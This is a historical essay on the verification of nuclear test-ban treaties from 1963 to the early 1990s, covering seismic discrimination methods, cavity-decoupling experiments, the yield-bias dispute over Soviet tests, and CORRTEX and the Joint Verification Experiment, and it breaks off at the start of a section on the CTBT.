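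The three governments signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty on 5 August 1963. It banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and any other explosion that spread radioactive debris beyond the borders of the country responsible. Underground tests that kept their debris within those borders remained legal. The treaty required no inspections or control posts, because each side could watch for violations with its own instruments.

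The Joint Chiefs supported the partial ban on four conditions: an extensive programme of underground tests, well-equipped weapons laboratories, readiness to resume atmospheric testing, and better monitoring. Kennedy accepted them, and in September the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. Glenn Seaborg, then chairman of the AEC, later wrote that Kennedy's support for the conditions may have won over the Joint Chiefs, but "at a very heavy price for the cause of disarmament". Bethe regretted the failure to ban all tests but welcomed the treaty as a first step. Teller opposed it, saying the country needed atmospheric tests to learn more about the effects of weapons.

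### Was verification the real obstacle?

Richards and Zavales argue that pessimism about seismology "helped strongly" to prevent a comprehensive treaty, and that it was mistaken. They estimate that the 170-post network proposed in 1958 would have monitored events down to about magnitude 3, although American officials at the time were asking only for monitoring down to magnitude 4. This is a good argument against the estimates of 1959 and 1960, but it is weaker for 1963, when nobody was offering to build that network and the Soviet Union would accept only three automatic stations. American seismologists also still lacked a reliable way to identify small explosions from a distance, and they had just badly misjudged one, Gnome.

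The administration seems to have taken the technical question seriously, since it reduced its demands as the evidence improved. But it also needed the votes of two-thirds of the Senate. Jacobson and Stein note that many senators had grave doubts about a treaty with seven inspections, and judge that approval of one with three would have been "virtually impossible". Even the partial ban, which raised no inspection problem and had the backing of the Joint Chiefs, would have failed if 15 of the 80 senators who supported it had changed sides. According to Seaborg, Kennedy also wanted much more than the two-thirds minimum, so that the treaty would be a convincing first step towards a better world order.

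Much of the opposition from the military and the laboratories would have remained even if seismology had been better. In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs argued that the United States could keep its lead in nuclear weapons only through an energetic test programme "in all environments". John Foster, the director of Livermore, opposed even the partial ban on technical and military grounds. No seismic network could fully resolve the complaint about undetectable tests, because a ban on all explosions will always cover some that are too small to detect. Officials who wanted to keep testing had an incentive to emphasise the problems of verification, but that does not mean the problems were imaginary.

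The main Soviet objection to inspections was that they would be used for spying. Kennedy promised not to use them for this, and the Western proposals included precautions against it. But Eisenhower had seen inspections as a way to open up Soviet society, and the arms control agency counted pressure on the Soviet Union to open its territory as an important advantage of its 1962 proposal. Khrushchev had something to hide even if he never intended to cheat. He wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". If that was why he opposed inspections, no technical argument about the right number could have persuaded him to accept many.

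The Soviet return to testing in 1961 did further damage. In June of that year Khrushchev had told Kennedy that the Soviet Union would not resume tests before the United States did. The Soviet Union resumed first, on 1 September, with a series that had clearly taken a long time to prepare and that included a 58-megaton explosion, the largest ever. A panel under Bethe concluded that much of the preliminary research had taken place during the moratorium. The Soviet tests made it much harder to defend any agreement that relied on Soviet promises, including another unpoliced moratorium on underground tests. They were not evidence about whether a secret underground explosion could escape detection, since the Soviet government announced that it was resuming. They also suggest that the Soviet leadership, like the American military, had its own reasons to test.

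These obstacles were connected. The United States asked for inspections because its seismologists could not identify every event from a distance, and Khrushchev refused them. Better ways to identify events would have reduced the number of inspections Kennedy had to demand, and might have made a treaty with three inspections, or none, much easier to defend. He would still have needed the Senate's approval, and the Joint Chiefs had enough influence there to make continued underground testing a condition of the partial ban.

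## Surface waves solve identification, and decoupling is tried with nuclear explosions (1963–1976)

The Western delegates who went to Moscow in July 1963 wanted inspections because seismologists could not reliably tell a small explosion from an earthquake at a distance. Six weeks before they arrived, a scientific journal had published a method that would largely solve this problem, but Richards and Zavales judge that it came too late to affect the negotiations. The method needed a reasonably strong signal, so it did not remove the objection that a tester could muffle an explosion in a cavity. Over the next 13 years, American and Soviet scientists tested muffling with nuclear explosions.

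### Comparing surface waves with P-waves

The first-motion test had failed because a P-wave at a distant station often emerges gradually from the background noise, with no clear initial movement up or down. Seismologists therefore looked for differences in the rest of the signal.

In 1962 Don Leet, a Harvard seismologist who specialised in quarry blasts, pointed out that seismic records of distant nuclear explosions often had a strong P-wave and no S-wave. Earthquakes usually produce stronger S-waves than P-waves, so a "lonesome P", as Leet called it, suggested an explosion. But many nuclear explosions also produced S-waves, which made this criterion unreliable. Seismologists turned the idea into a useful method only in the 1990s, with careful measurements of regional waves.

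Surface waves were more dependable. In their June 1963 paper, James Brune and two colleagues compared more than 100 earthquakes with 35 explosions in California and Nevada. When they matched events whose fast vibrations were the same size, most of the earthquakes had surface waves 5 to 10 times larger than the largest from any explosion.

Part of the reason is the size and duration of the source. P-waves at distant stations typically oscillate 0.5 to 5 times a second, while surface waves take about 20 seconds per oscillation. A fault usually slips over a larger area than the zone of rock a bomb crushes, and the slip lasts longer than the crushing, so an earthquake puts more of its energy into slow waves.

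Analysts use this difference by plotting each event's surface-wave magnitude (Ms) against its body-wave magnitude (mb), a method called the Ms:mb discriminant. Earthquakes cluster around one line and explosions around a lower one. Distant stations can measure both magnitudes, so a government could use the method without putting instruments in the country it was monitoring.

Liebermann and Pomeroy, two American seismologists, applied it to Long Shot, a 1965 American test in the Aleutian Islands. The explosion had an Ms of only 3.9. An earthquake with the same mb would have had an Ms of about 6.1, with surface waves roughly 160 times larger. They then used the method to identify two events in southern Algeria, where France had been testing, as underground nuclear explosions.

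Long Shot was an unusually clear case. A 1971 study of explosions and earthquakes in Nevada found that the two lines were 0.8 magnitude units apart, so the earthquakes' surface waves were on average about six times larger. The method worked there to below mb 4, and the lines did not converge for smaller events. It might therefore work for even smaller explosions if stations could detect their surface waves, which are easily lost in the noise. The study was not released for several years, so it could not immediately influence public debate.

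The method also gave seismologists a positive sign of an explosion to use in deciding which events to inspect. In late 1959 the Soviet scientists at Geneva had wanted to inspect only events with such signs, and the Western scientists had replied that there were none. The first-motion test could only identify earthquakes, and every event it did not identify remained suspect. Now an event with a strong P-wave and weak surface waves looked like an explosion, although this could not show whether the explosion was nuclear or chemical.

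### How good monitoring was by the late 1960s

In 1983 Lynn Sykes, a seismologist at Columbia University, and his colleagues reported that 90 percent of events of mb 4.5 or above were clearly earthquakes because they were more than 30 km deep or more than 25 km out to sea. Comparing Ms with mb identified all the others. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's counts, about 2,700 earthquakes a year worldwide reach that magnitude, so analysts would have needed the Ms:mb comparison for about 270.

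A coupled explosion of mb 4.5 has a yield of about 5 kt in Nevada and a little over 1 kt at Semipalatinsk. The 1958 experts had hoped to identify 90 percent of earthquakes equivalent to 5 kt, and seismologists could now identify practically all of them.

Richards and Zavales conclude that by the late 1960s monitoring had reached the level the United States wanted in 1963, although nobody had built the network proposed in 1958. Their evidence is strongest for a treaty with a limit at magnitude 4.75, like the one the United States proposed in 1960. They write that even for such a treaty, the worldwide standardized network would have needed more stations to cover Eurasia well.

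The evidence is weaker for the comprehensive ban that the governments were discussing in 1963. American officials then wanted monitoring down to magnitude 4, and the main evidence that analysts could identify events that small comes from the Nevada study. About 116 earthquakes a year between magnitudes 4.0 and 4.5 occurred on Soviet land, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's counts. Analysts could have ruled out many of them as explosions by their depth, but it is less certain that they could have identified the rest in the late 1960s.

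Richards and Zavales estimate that the 1958 network would have detected events down to magnitude 3. That would have beaten the American requirement by a factor of about ten in wave size and about twenty in yield. They base the estimate on other networks, such as the one later set up for the CTBT, whose 50 primary stations detect events down to about magnitude 3.25 in Eurasia and North America. Those stations have much newer instruments, so the 1958 network might not have performed as well in its early years. Detecting an event of magnitude 3 is also easier than identifying it.

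Much of the new evidence came from underground tests, which the LTBT still allowed. Nuclear states carried out more than 1,500 of them in the three decades after 1963, about one a week. NORSAR (1975), the operator of a large seismic array in Norway, compared 60 presumed nuclear explosions in Eurasia with 45 presumed earthquakes, all from 1971 to 1974, whereas the 1958 experts had worked from one explosion. But serious work on a comprehensive ban had stopped, so no government had to decide whether the new results met its earlier requirements.

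### Salmon and Sterling

Project Dribble, the American plan to test decoupling with nuclear explosions, was part of Project Vela. The planners wanted six explosions, some coupled and some in cavities, but ran out of money after exploratory drilling. When they resumed in September 1962, they planned a cavity for a 100-ton explosion and expected the work to take a year and cost $3.2 million. By 1965 they had spent more than that without starting to build the cavity, according to Richards and Zavales.

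Richards and Zavales take this as a sign of how hard it is to carry out a decoupled test, even for a team with no need to hide. It is only a rough guide, because funding caused some of the delay, and a government determined to cheat might spend more.

The scientists used one nuclear explosion to create a cavity for another. On 22 October 1964 they set off Salmon, a coupled 5.3 kt explosion, 828 metres down in a salt dome near Hattiesburg, Mississippi. Sykes (1991), in *Yields of Underground Nuclear Explosions at Azgir and Shagan River, USSR*, gives the cavity's volume as 19,400 cubic metres, the volume of a sphere about 33 metres across. Rubble and melted salt had collected at the bottom. On 3 December 1966 the scientists set off Sterling, a 0.38 kt bomb, inside the cavity.

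Both explosions were in the same place, which made the effect of the cavity easier to measure. Sterling's yield was about 14 times smaller than Salmon's, so its slow waves would also have been about 14 times smaller if both bombs had been coupled. The scientists estimated a decoupling factor of about 70, which means Sterling's waves were around 1,000 times smaller than Salmon's.

The team could check the factor of 70 against a chemical explosion, equivalent to 2.7 tons of TNT, that they had set off in solid salt about 350 metres away, sixteen days before Sterling. If the factor was right, Sterling's 380 tons should have produced the same signal as a 5.4-ton nuclear explosion in solid salt. Chemical explosives are thought to produce slow waves about twice as large as those from a nuclear explosion of the same energy, so the 2.7-ton chemical explosion should have produced about the same signal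 as Sterling. Murphy and Barker (1994), in *Seismic Identification Analyses of Cavity Decoupled Nuclear and Chemical Explosions*, report that the two signals were generally quite similar. The original analysis put the uncertainty in the factor of 70 at plus or minus 20.

The Sterling test confirmed that a cavity could muffle a nuclear explosion, but the effect was weaker than the factor of about 125 calculated just beforehand.

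The bomb was 1.8 times larger than the Latter criterion allowed for that cavity, but two seismologists, Denny and Goodman, re-examined the data in 1990 and concluded that this explained little of the shortfall. In their view, Sterling had been nearly fully decoupled, and a bigger cavity would not have raised the factor above about 70. They also found that the salt had not behaved elastically within about 80 metres of the bomb, although the theory assumed elastic behaviour from the cavity wall outward.

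Sterling showed only that a 380-ton explosion could look like one of about 5 tons, but people have since extrapolated much further. The National Research Council criticised a claim that decoupling could make a 70 kt test look like a 1 kt test and so hide it from the CTBT's monitoring system. It pointed out that nobody could fully decouple 70 kt, and that the system would confidently detect a 1 kt test anyway.

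A cheat would also have trouble copying the method. Sykes calculated that, under Sterling's conditions, the explosion that makes the cavity must be about 14 times larger than the test it will muffle, or about 25 times larger if the tester keeps to the Latter criterion. To hide a 1 kt test, a state would first need a coupled explosion of 14 to 25 kt. In the salt of western Kazakhstan, that would have a magnitude of about 5.4 to 5.6, which stations around the world would easily record. A state could reuse a cavity made before a ban, but Sykes noted that the United States knew where the Soviet Union had set off such explosions in salt.

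### A larger explosion at Azgir

The Soviet Union carried out a similar pair of explosions at Azgir, a site in western Kazakhstan with many salt domes. The second bomb was more than 20 times as powerful as Sterling and overloaded its cavity.

| | Mississippi | Azgir |
|---|---|---|
| Explosion that made the cavity | 5.3 kt, October 1964 | 64 kt, December 1971 |
| Depth | 828 m | 987 m |
| Average width of the cavity | About 33 m | About 74 m |
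| Explosion inside the cavity | 0.38 kt, December 1966 | 8–10 kt, March 1976 |
| Yield compared with the Latter limit | 1.8 times | At least 3 times |
| Decoupling factor | About 70 | 12–15 |

The Azgir factor is calculated from two magnitudes, 6.06 for the coupled 64 kt explosion of 1971 and 4.06 for the cavity explosion. The difference of two units means that the cavity explosion's waves were 100 times smaller. If its yield was 8 kt, the lower yield accounts for a factor of 8, leaving 12.5 for the cavity, because amplitude is proportional to yield for coupled explosions at the same depth. If its yield was 10 kt, the cavity's factor is just under 16.

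This result undercut the claim that a tester could greatly overload a cavity and still hide the explosion. After the small chemical explosions of Project Cowboy, Albert Latter had concluded that a cavity meant for 1 or 2 kt could muffle 20 kt by a factor of about 30. The Azgir cavity was overloaded far less, yet it muffled the explosion by half that factor or less. According to the National Research Council, computer models adjusted to match Sterling also failed at Azgir, predicting a factor of 50 to 65. A tester relying on such models could have expected a signal about four times weaker than the real one.

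Seismic stations outside the Soviet Union recorded the 1976 explosion. Murphy and Barker analysed the recording from the NORSAR array, about 2,800 km away, which gave a magnitude of 3.9. The National Research Council reports that many stations in Europe and Asia recorded the explosion well, as did stations as far away as Canada. News reports at the time said that analysts had promptly identified it as a decoupled nuclear test. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, writes that the cavity hid the explosion from seismic observation outside the Soviet Union, but presents no station data to support this.

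The location helped the analysts, because Azgir has hardly any earthquakes and the Soviet Union had already set off nuclear explosions there. But a signal from the area did not necessarily come from a nuclear explosion. NORSAR's catalogue for October 1971 to October 1981 contains more than 180 events in the surrounding region. Most happened during working hours, which suggests that they were chemical explosions for mining or construction.

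### From these tests to a secret one

A fully decoupled explosion would have been much harder to identify than the one in 1976. The National Research Council calculated that a fully decoupled 1 kt explosion at Azgir would have a magnitude of about 2.4, while Sykes had earlier estimated 2.6. The Ms:mb method had not been shown to work anywhere near that level, because such a small explosion produces very weak surface waves. Decoupling could therefore make a test too small to identify by a proven method, even if a nearby station detected it.

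In salt regions with few earthquakes, the main difficulty would be telling a muffled nuclear test from an industrial blast. Murphy and Barker compared NORSAR's records of four nuclear explosions in cavities at Azgir with those of eight presumed chemical explosions, and some of the chemical ones looked very similar to the nuclear ones. In Mississippi, S-waves were two to three times stronger relative to P-waves for the chemical explosion than for Sterling. That might have helped distinguish them, but the two explosions were in different parts of the salt dome, and its shape may have caused some of the difference. Murphy and Barker wrote in 1994 that no consistently reliable method existed for telling nuclear and chemical explosions apart.

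The tests also left full decoupling untested at higher yields. Sterling, the only known nuclear explosion to have come close to it, was less than half a kiloton. *Tickling the Sleeping Dragon's Tail* (Frankel, Scouras and Ullrich, 2021), a study from the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, nevertheless takes Sterling as evidence that Russia or China could contemplate secret tests of up to 2 kt, though with some practical difficulty. This is physically plausible, because under the Latter criterion the Azgir cavity could have fully decoupled nearly 3 kt. The 8 kt explosion at Azgir would have needed a cavity with about three times the volume. But the study's claim assumes that Sterling's decoupling factor would hold at five times the yield.

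There is even less evidence from other rocks. In hard rock, chemical explosions of up to about 10 tons have given decoupling factors of 20 to 40, but nobody knows exactly how these translate to nuclear explosions. In 1985 the United States set off a small nuclear device, Mill Yard, in a cavity in soft rock in Nevada, and analysts still disagree about how much the cavity muffled it. Fully decoupling 1 kt in the same rock would have required a cavity with 96 times the volume.

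Neither country tried to keep its preparations secret. Both made their salt cavities with nuclear explosions, and about a hundred local residents found work at the Mississippi site, according to the Mississippi Department of Archives and History's *Nuclear Blasts in Mississippi*. To make a cavity without a large first explosion, a country trying to cheat would have to dig it or dissolve it out of salt. No country is known to have set off a decoupled nuclear explosion in a salt cavity made either way.

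Dissolving the salt leaves a cavity full of brine, which the tester would have to pump out because water transmits the shock so well. Between 1977 and 1979, Soviet scientists set off three bombs of less than 1 kt in a water-filled cavity at Azgir, and the signals were stronger than those from coupled explosions of the same yield in salt. NORSAR measured one of the three explosions at magnitude 4.1, slightly above its figure for the 8 to 10 kt explosion in the air-filled cavity.

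The National Research Council was surprised by how little evidence there was, because people had cited decoupling for 50 years as one of the main obstacles to verifying a ban. While nuclear testing continued, the United States could have repeated Sterling at a higher yield or in hard rock, but it did not consider such experiments important enough to fund, except at very small yields.

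## The threshold treaty, accusations of cheating and joint measurements (1974–1990)

Decoupling hardly mattered to the next test treaty, because nobody could build a cavity big enough to muffle the explosions it banned. On 3 July 1974, at a summit in Moscow, President Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty (TTBT), which limited underground weapons tests to 150 kt from 31 March 1976. They had failed to agree on limits for their missiles and bombers, and wanted the summit to produce some agreement. A companion treaty, signed in 1976, set the same limit for individual "peaceful" nuclear explosions, such as those used in engineering.

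The limit was more than ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, and seismologists could already identify much smaller explosions from a distance. They had little difficulty detecting a Soviet test, but it was hard to determine whether its yield was 150 kt or 200 kt.

The negotiators had foreseen this problem. Under a protocol to the TTBT, each side would give the other geological data and details of two calibration explosions for each distinct testing area, so that the other could work out how magnitude related to yield there. But the exchange would begin only when the treaty came into force, and the US Senate did not approve it until 1990. In the meantime, both governments said they would respect the limit. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, the Senate held back partly because it doubted that anyone could measure Soviet yields well enough. The delay held up data that might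 have improved those measurements, although many experts doubted the value of figures that the United States could not check.

The two governments also agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, because weapon designers cannot predict a yield exactly.

### Another attempt at a complete ban

From 1977 to 1980 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union resumed negotiations on a ban on all tests, and settled much of what had divided them in 1963. The Soviet Union had earlier offered three seismic stations on its territory, and now accepted in principle ten high-quality, tamper-resistant ones. Any party could ask to inspect the site of a suspicious event if it presented its evidence. The other party could refuse, but would have to give its reasons.

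The United States had therefore dropped its demand for a fixed number of compulsory inspections. Progress in seismology made this easier to defend, since analysts could now identify most seismic events without visiting the site. The negotiators had still not settled several practical matters, including the equipment for the stations and a Soviet demand that Britain also accept ten stations. Britain was willing to accept only one. The talks adjourned in November 1980, and the new Reagan administration declined to resume them.

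Seismologists and weapons scientists continued the argument in print. Sykes and Evernden (1982), in *The Verification of a Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban*, argued that seismic networks could monitor a total ban even if a country took extreme measures to hide its tests. A 1985 paper from the Livermore weapons laboratory, *Seismic verification of underground explosions*, called a verifiable comprehensive ban "a contradiction in terms", because no technology can rule out very small explosions. Sykes and Evernden were mainly concerned with explosions of about a kiloton and above, so both claims could be true. Better instruments could not answer the Livermore objection, just as they could not answer the Joint Chiefs' 1963 complaint about undetectable tests.

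The Reagan administration also had a reason to keep testing that had nothing to do with seismology. It said in 1986 that some testing would be necessary for as long as the United States relied on nuclear weapons for deterrence. The Soviet Union was then observing a moratorium on its own tests, which lasted from August 1985 to February 1987. Von Hippel, Feiveson and Paine wrote in *A Low-Threshold Nuclear Test Ban* (1987) that the administration, supported by the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the laboratories, had "flatly rejected" a comprehensive ban for the foreseeable future. Sykes, who had been on the American team that negotiated the TTBT, argued in *False and Misleading Claims about Verification during the Senate Debate* (2000) that worries about verification had long stood in for a larger disagreement about how to keep the country safe.

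### How a Nevada formula inflated Soviet yields

Immediately after the 150 kt limit took effect, the largest Soviet tests had a magnitude of about 5.8. Over the next few years they rose to 6.2. To convert these figures into yields, American analysts started from explosions of known size in Nevada, where hot rock weakens the P-waves and the same bomb registers a lower magnitude than at the Soviet sites. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, gave the Nevada relation for large explosions as

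log Y = 1.25 mb − 4.95

For a magnitude of 6.2, this gives 7.75 − 4.95 = 2.80, and 10 to the power 2.80 is about 630 kt. That would be more than four times the limit. To correct for the difference in rock, analysts first subtract the "bias", which is the amount by which a Soviet explosion's magnitude exceeds that of an equal explosion in Nevada. Small changes in the bias have a large effect:

| Bias subtracted | Yield at mb 5.8 | Yield at mb 6.2 |
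|---|---|---|
| None | 200 kt | 630 kt |
| 0.20 (official US figure from 1977) | 110 kt | 355 kt |
| 0.35 | 75 kt | 230 kt |
| 0.45 (Evernden and Marsh's figure for Semipalatinsk) | 55 kt | 175 kt |
| 0.50 | 45–50 kt | 150 kt |

Seismologists had several ways to estimate the bias without Soviet help. One was to calculate each yield a second time from surface waves with a period of about 20 seconds. Hot rock hardly weakens these waves, so one formula works for hard rock anywhere. Evernden and Marsh did this for 33 Soviet explosions. The uncorrected P-wave yields were three to four times as large as the surface-wave yields. In the Nevada relation, a factor of 3.5 in yield corresponds to a magnitude difference of 0.44.

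One objection to this method was that an explosion can release strain already stored in the rock, which changes the surface waves. Evernden and Marsh accepted that this could leave an error of about 0.1 in the surface-wave magnitude of some tests, but by their formula that changes the estimated yield by only about 20 percent, too little to account for a factor of three or four.

A second method used travel times. Hot rock slows and weakens P-waves, so later arrivals have smaller amplitudes. The Soviet Union had published arrival times from a station at Semipalatinsk for decades, and Evernden used them to estimate a bias of 0.45. Another technique, based on the mix of frequencies in the signal, gave 0.35. All these results were well above the official 0.2.

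Sykes pointed to a check on the bias that did not depend on wave paths. According to American intelligence estimates, the warheads that the Soviet Union deployed on new missiles between 1973 and 1976 had yields of 300 to 600 kt. With a bias of 0.2, hardly any earlier Soviet tests fell in that range, but five came out at 600 to 800 kt, a size with no known use. With a bias of 0.35, the five came out at 400 to 500 kt. This suggests that the larger bias was more accurate, though it assumes that the Soviet Union tested the warheads at full yield and that the intelligence estimates were right.

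Evernden and Marsh wrote that Defense Department studies had shown the bias by the early 1970s, but that the government refused to accept it until 1977. It then chose a figure of 0.2 without ever explaining why, despite evidence for at least 0.4 at Semipalatinsk. Both men criticized the official position, and Evernden was defending his own research. But the government revised its figure again in the mid-1980s, which supports their main point.

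Even with their preferred correction, five of the largest tests averaged about 175 kt, still over the limit. Evernden and Marsh expected some seismological detail to explain the excess and saw no military advantage in testing at 175 kt instead of 150. Sykes later fitted a relation for Semipalatinsk using explosions of announced yield, mb = 4.48 + 0.79 log Y, which puts magnitude 6.2 at almost exactly 150 kt. The other Semipalatinsk relation, published in 1992, gives about 215 kt for the same magnitude. At 150 kt the two relations differ by only 0.12 magnitude units, less than the error that the choice of stations had caused for Rainier. Analysts could not tell a legal test from a slightly illegal one by magnitude alone unless they had calibrated the site very carefully.

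### The charge of a "likely violation"

Conservative critics treated the high estimates as proof. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984) referred simply to "Soviet violations" of the TTBT. The Reagan administration was a little more careful, telling Congress in March 1987 that a number of Soviet tests constituted a "likely violation".

Its case had some basis. The Office of Technology Assessment counted about 10 Soviet explosions, out of more than 200 since 1974, with central estimates above 150 kt, depending on the method. Officials also argued that seismology was too imprecise to catch cheating. Robert Barker, the lead American negotiator on test limits, told senators that estimates were uncertain by a factor of two, so a test measured at 150 kt might have been as large as 300 kt.

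The Office of Technology Assessment thought this misleading. With that uncertainty, a 300 kt test has only about one chance in 40 of looking like 150 kt or less. The chance that two such tests would both look that small is one in 1,600, and for three it is one in 64,000. These odds assume that the errors vary randomly from test to test. If analysts had underestimated every explosion at a site by the same factor, repeated tests would not have exposed the cheating. But the known error at the Soviet sites made tests look too large.

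Random error also produces some false alarms. If a country conducts 20 tests at exactly 150 kt and the uncertainty is a factor of two, there is a 92 percent chance that at least one will be estimated at 225 kt or more. When analysts applied the same methods to American tests, about as many appeared to exceed the limit as Soviet tests had.

The most telling disagreement came from Livermore, a weapons laboratory with no incentive to make a test ban look easy to verify. Michael May, a senior figure there, wrote that its internal documents reported "no evidence that the Soviets had cheated". The laboratory's director repeated this to Congress in 1985, and in 1987 the head of its verification programme reported that the Soviet tests were consistent with a 150 kt limit. These findings don't exclude a few tests slightly over the limit, but they leave little support for a charge of deliberate cheating.

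Seismologists could measure Soviet yields better than before, and the alleged violations had shrunk. Yet the administration maintained its accusation and demanded greater precision than officials had accepted in 1974. Both choices made the treaty look less verifiable.

### American instruments in Kazakhstan

The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), a private American environmental group, was the first to put American seismometers near the Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk. On 28 May 1986 it agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up three stations around the site, with three more to follow near the Nevada site. Berger, Brune and colleagues report in *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program* that a team from three American universities opened the first station on 9 July, six weeks later. American scientists were now working beside Soviet ones, whereas in 1963 the Soviet Union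 had offered sealed automatic instruments.

The first station opened during the Soviet moratorium, so it had no Soviet nuclear tests to record. The scientists studied background noise, earthquakes and chemical explosions instead. In September 1987 they set off three large chemical charges to see how well the rock carried high-frequency seismic waves. One station clearly recorded a 10-ton explosion from 255 km away, even though waves from a large earthquake near New Zealand arrived at the same moment.

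These results suggest that a station at the same distance would probably have had a good chance of detecting a fully decoupled 1 kt test. Such a test produces slow waves like those of a coupled nuclear explosion of about 14 tons, which are slightly weaker than those of a 10-ton chemical charge. However, putting every part of the Soviet Union within 255 km of a station would take more than 100 stations, and the rock might not transmit the waves equally well everywhere.

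### Could high frequencies defeat decoupling?

Because a cavity muffles high-frequency waves less than low-frequency ones, some seismologists thought that recording at high frequencies would largely solve the problem. The Office of Technology Assessment put the decoupling factor at about 70 for low frequencies but only 7 to 10 for high ones, so at high frequencies a muffled 1 kt test would look like a coupled test of 100 to 140 tons. In a 1986 review, Evernden, Charles Archambeau and their colleague Cranswick therefore argued that monitors could identify much smaller explosions than most estimates allowed. The method depended on stations inside the Soviet Union.

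High-frequency recording had already made it harder to evade detection in another way, by waiting for a large earthquake and hiding an explosion in its waves. One Norwegian recording captured a Soviet test of about half a kiloton, set off little more than a minute after the waves from a large earthquake in the eastern Soviet Union arrived. The explosion was invisible on the ordinary record but stood out plainly when analysts filtered out the slower vibrations.

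Critics doubted that such results applied to the whole Soviet Union. The evidence came from the United States and a small area around Semipalatinsk, and nobody knew how quickly high frequencies would fade elsewhere. Analysts who detected a muffled test would also have to distinguish it from a mining blast. Mines often fire their charges in a rapid series, about a fifth of a second apart, which can leave a recognisable pattern. Some mining blasts leave no such pattern, so its absence does not show that an explosion was nuclear.

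The Office of Technology Assessment did not settle this dispute in its 1988 report. Seismologists agreed that high frequencies were useful, it found, but they would probably go on disagreeing about how useful until they had records from across the Soviet Union. Its advisory panel included test-ban supporters such as Sykes and Panofsky as well as scientists from Livermore and Los Alamos, though the panel did not formally endorse the conclusions. On the question of how small a test monitors could catch despite evasion, it gave different answers for different yields:

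| Yield | Could monitors catch a determined cheat? |
|---|---|
| Above 10 kt | Yes, with high confidence, even from outside the Soviet Union |
| From 1–2 kt to 10 kt | Only with stations throughout the country, controls on large chemical explosions and limits on opportunities for decoupling |
| Below 1–2 kt | Not reliably: stations might detect a muffled test, but analysts could not confidently identify it |

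For the middle range, most experts thought a good internal network could monitor a limit of about 5 kt, though individual opinions ran from 1 to 10 kt. In 1960, Latter had claimed that a cavity could hide 100 kt. Nearly 30 years of evidence had since ended the dispute over the larger yields, but experts still disagreed about the smaller ones.

The report outlined a treaty that would start with a 10 kt limit and a network built to monitor a limit of 1 or 2 kt. The parties would lower the treaty's limit as they learned what the network could do. The American proposal of 1960 had followed much the same logic, but the Reagan administration had other priorities.

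### A cable in the ground

Since 1983 the administration had been promoting CORRTEX, a different way to measure yields. Before a test, engineers drill a second hole beside the one that holds the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. The shock wave from the explosion crushes the cable and shortens its working length. Instruments send pulses down the cable and time their return, which shows how far the shock has travelled at each moment.

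The method works because a larger explosion drives a faster shock. In the earliest stage, the speed of the shock is roughly proportional to

√(W/R³)

where W is the yield and R is the distance from the bomb. At the same distance in the same rock, four times the yield therefore doubles the speed. As the shock weakens, its speed depends more on the rock and less on the bomb. In granite this change happens at about 20 metres for a 150 kt explosion but at only about 4 metres for 1 kt, according to Lamb (1988), in *Monitoring Yields of Underground Nuclear Tests Using Hydrodynamic Methods*. For small tests, engineers would have to drill the second hole within 2 to 5 metres of the first, which was at or beyond the limit of what they could do.

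The administration wanted to use CORRTEX at every Soviet test above 50 kt and expected it to be accurate to a factor of 1.3. Some officials told Congress that its measurements were "direct" and free of bias. Lamb, a physicist, rejected both claims. Like seismology, CORRTEX estimates yield from a signal that has passed through rock, and the shape of the container holding the bomb can distort the result. He estimated that the best seismic methods were accurate to a factor of 1.5 to 1.6 without calibration and, with calibration, to a factor of 1.3, no worse than CORRTEX.

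CORRTEX was also far more intrusive. Foreign staff would have to spend about ten weeks at the test site, and their cables might pick up electrical signals that revealed details of the weapon. It was no use against secret tests, because the tester had to announce the explosion and let the monitors in beforehand. The Soviet Union preferred to use it once or twice to calibrate each site and then rely on seismology. This was technically reasonable, and it would have supplied the calibration whose absence had caused so much of the trouble.

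### The Joint Verification Experiment

In December 1987 Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, agreed to try both methods at both test sites. Twenty experts from each country toured the other's site the next month, and the two governments signed a 105-page agreement on the details in May 1988. Each government also shared the yields and seismic records of five of its earlier tests, which gave American analysts some of the information they had lacked since 1974.

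One weakness of the design was that it provided no independent yield figure to judge the methods against. The Soviet Union had first suggested that each country supply the bomb for the explosion at the other's site, so that the visitors would know roughly what yield to expect, but in the end each country used its own bomb. The two sides therefore agreed to treat the result from a cable in the bomb's own hole as the true yield.

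The American explosion, Kearsarge, took place in Nevada on 17 August 1988. According to press reports that Lamb cites, the designers expected about 140 kt, and the American seismic network confirmed this. But the two CORRTEX measurements gave slightly more than 150 kt and slightly more than 160 kt, so the method that the administration had promoted as more accurate had apparently shown an American test breaking the treaty limit.

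The State Department had said that CORRTEX was accurate to a factor of 1.15 in Nevada. Lamb calculated that if this was right and the yield was 140 kt, the chance of two readings that high was about one in 300. With a factor of 1.3, the figure claimed for the Soviet site, the chance of a single reading as high as 160 kt would have been about one in six. One explosion cannot show which method is better, and the true yield might have been above 140 kt. But this one did show that CORRTEX could produce the same kind of false alarm as seismology.

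The Soviet explosion followed at Semipalatinsk in September. Priestley, Walter and colleagues (*Regional seismic recordings of the Soviet nuclear explosion*, 1990) recorded it at four stations within 750 km. They used Lg waves, which travel through the crust and so avoid most of the deep hot rock that had distorted comparisons between the two sites. From the Nevada relation between the size of these waves and yield, they estimated 118 kt, comfortably below the limit.

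The two governments then combined the methods in new protocols, which provided for CORRTEX-type measurements, seismic monitoring inside the other country and on-site inspections. Both countries ratified the TTBT in 1990, and it came into force on 11 December, more than 16 years after Nixon and Brezhnev had signed it. The Soviet Union had carried out its last nuclear test that October, so American teams never used the new rights to measure a Soviet explosion.

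## The comprehensive treaty, the US Senate and the National Academies (1993–2012)

In November 1993 the United States began a research programme to prepare for monitoring a ban on all nuclear explosions. Diplomats negotiated the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) in Geneva over the next few years and opened it for signature in September 1996. All five recognised nuclear powers signed it less than six years after the last Soviet test. President Clinton sent it to the Senate in 1997, and the Senate rejected it in 1999 after a debate in which decoupling again played a large part.

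### A ban with no lower limit

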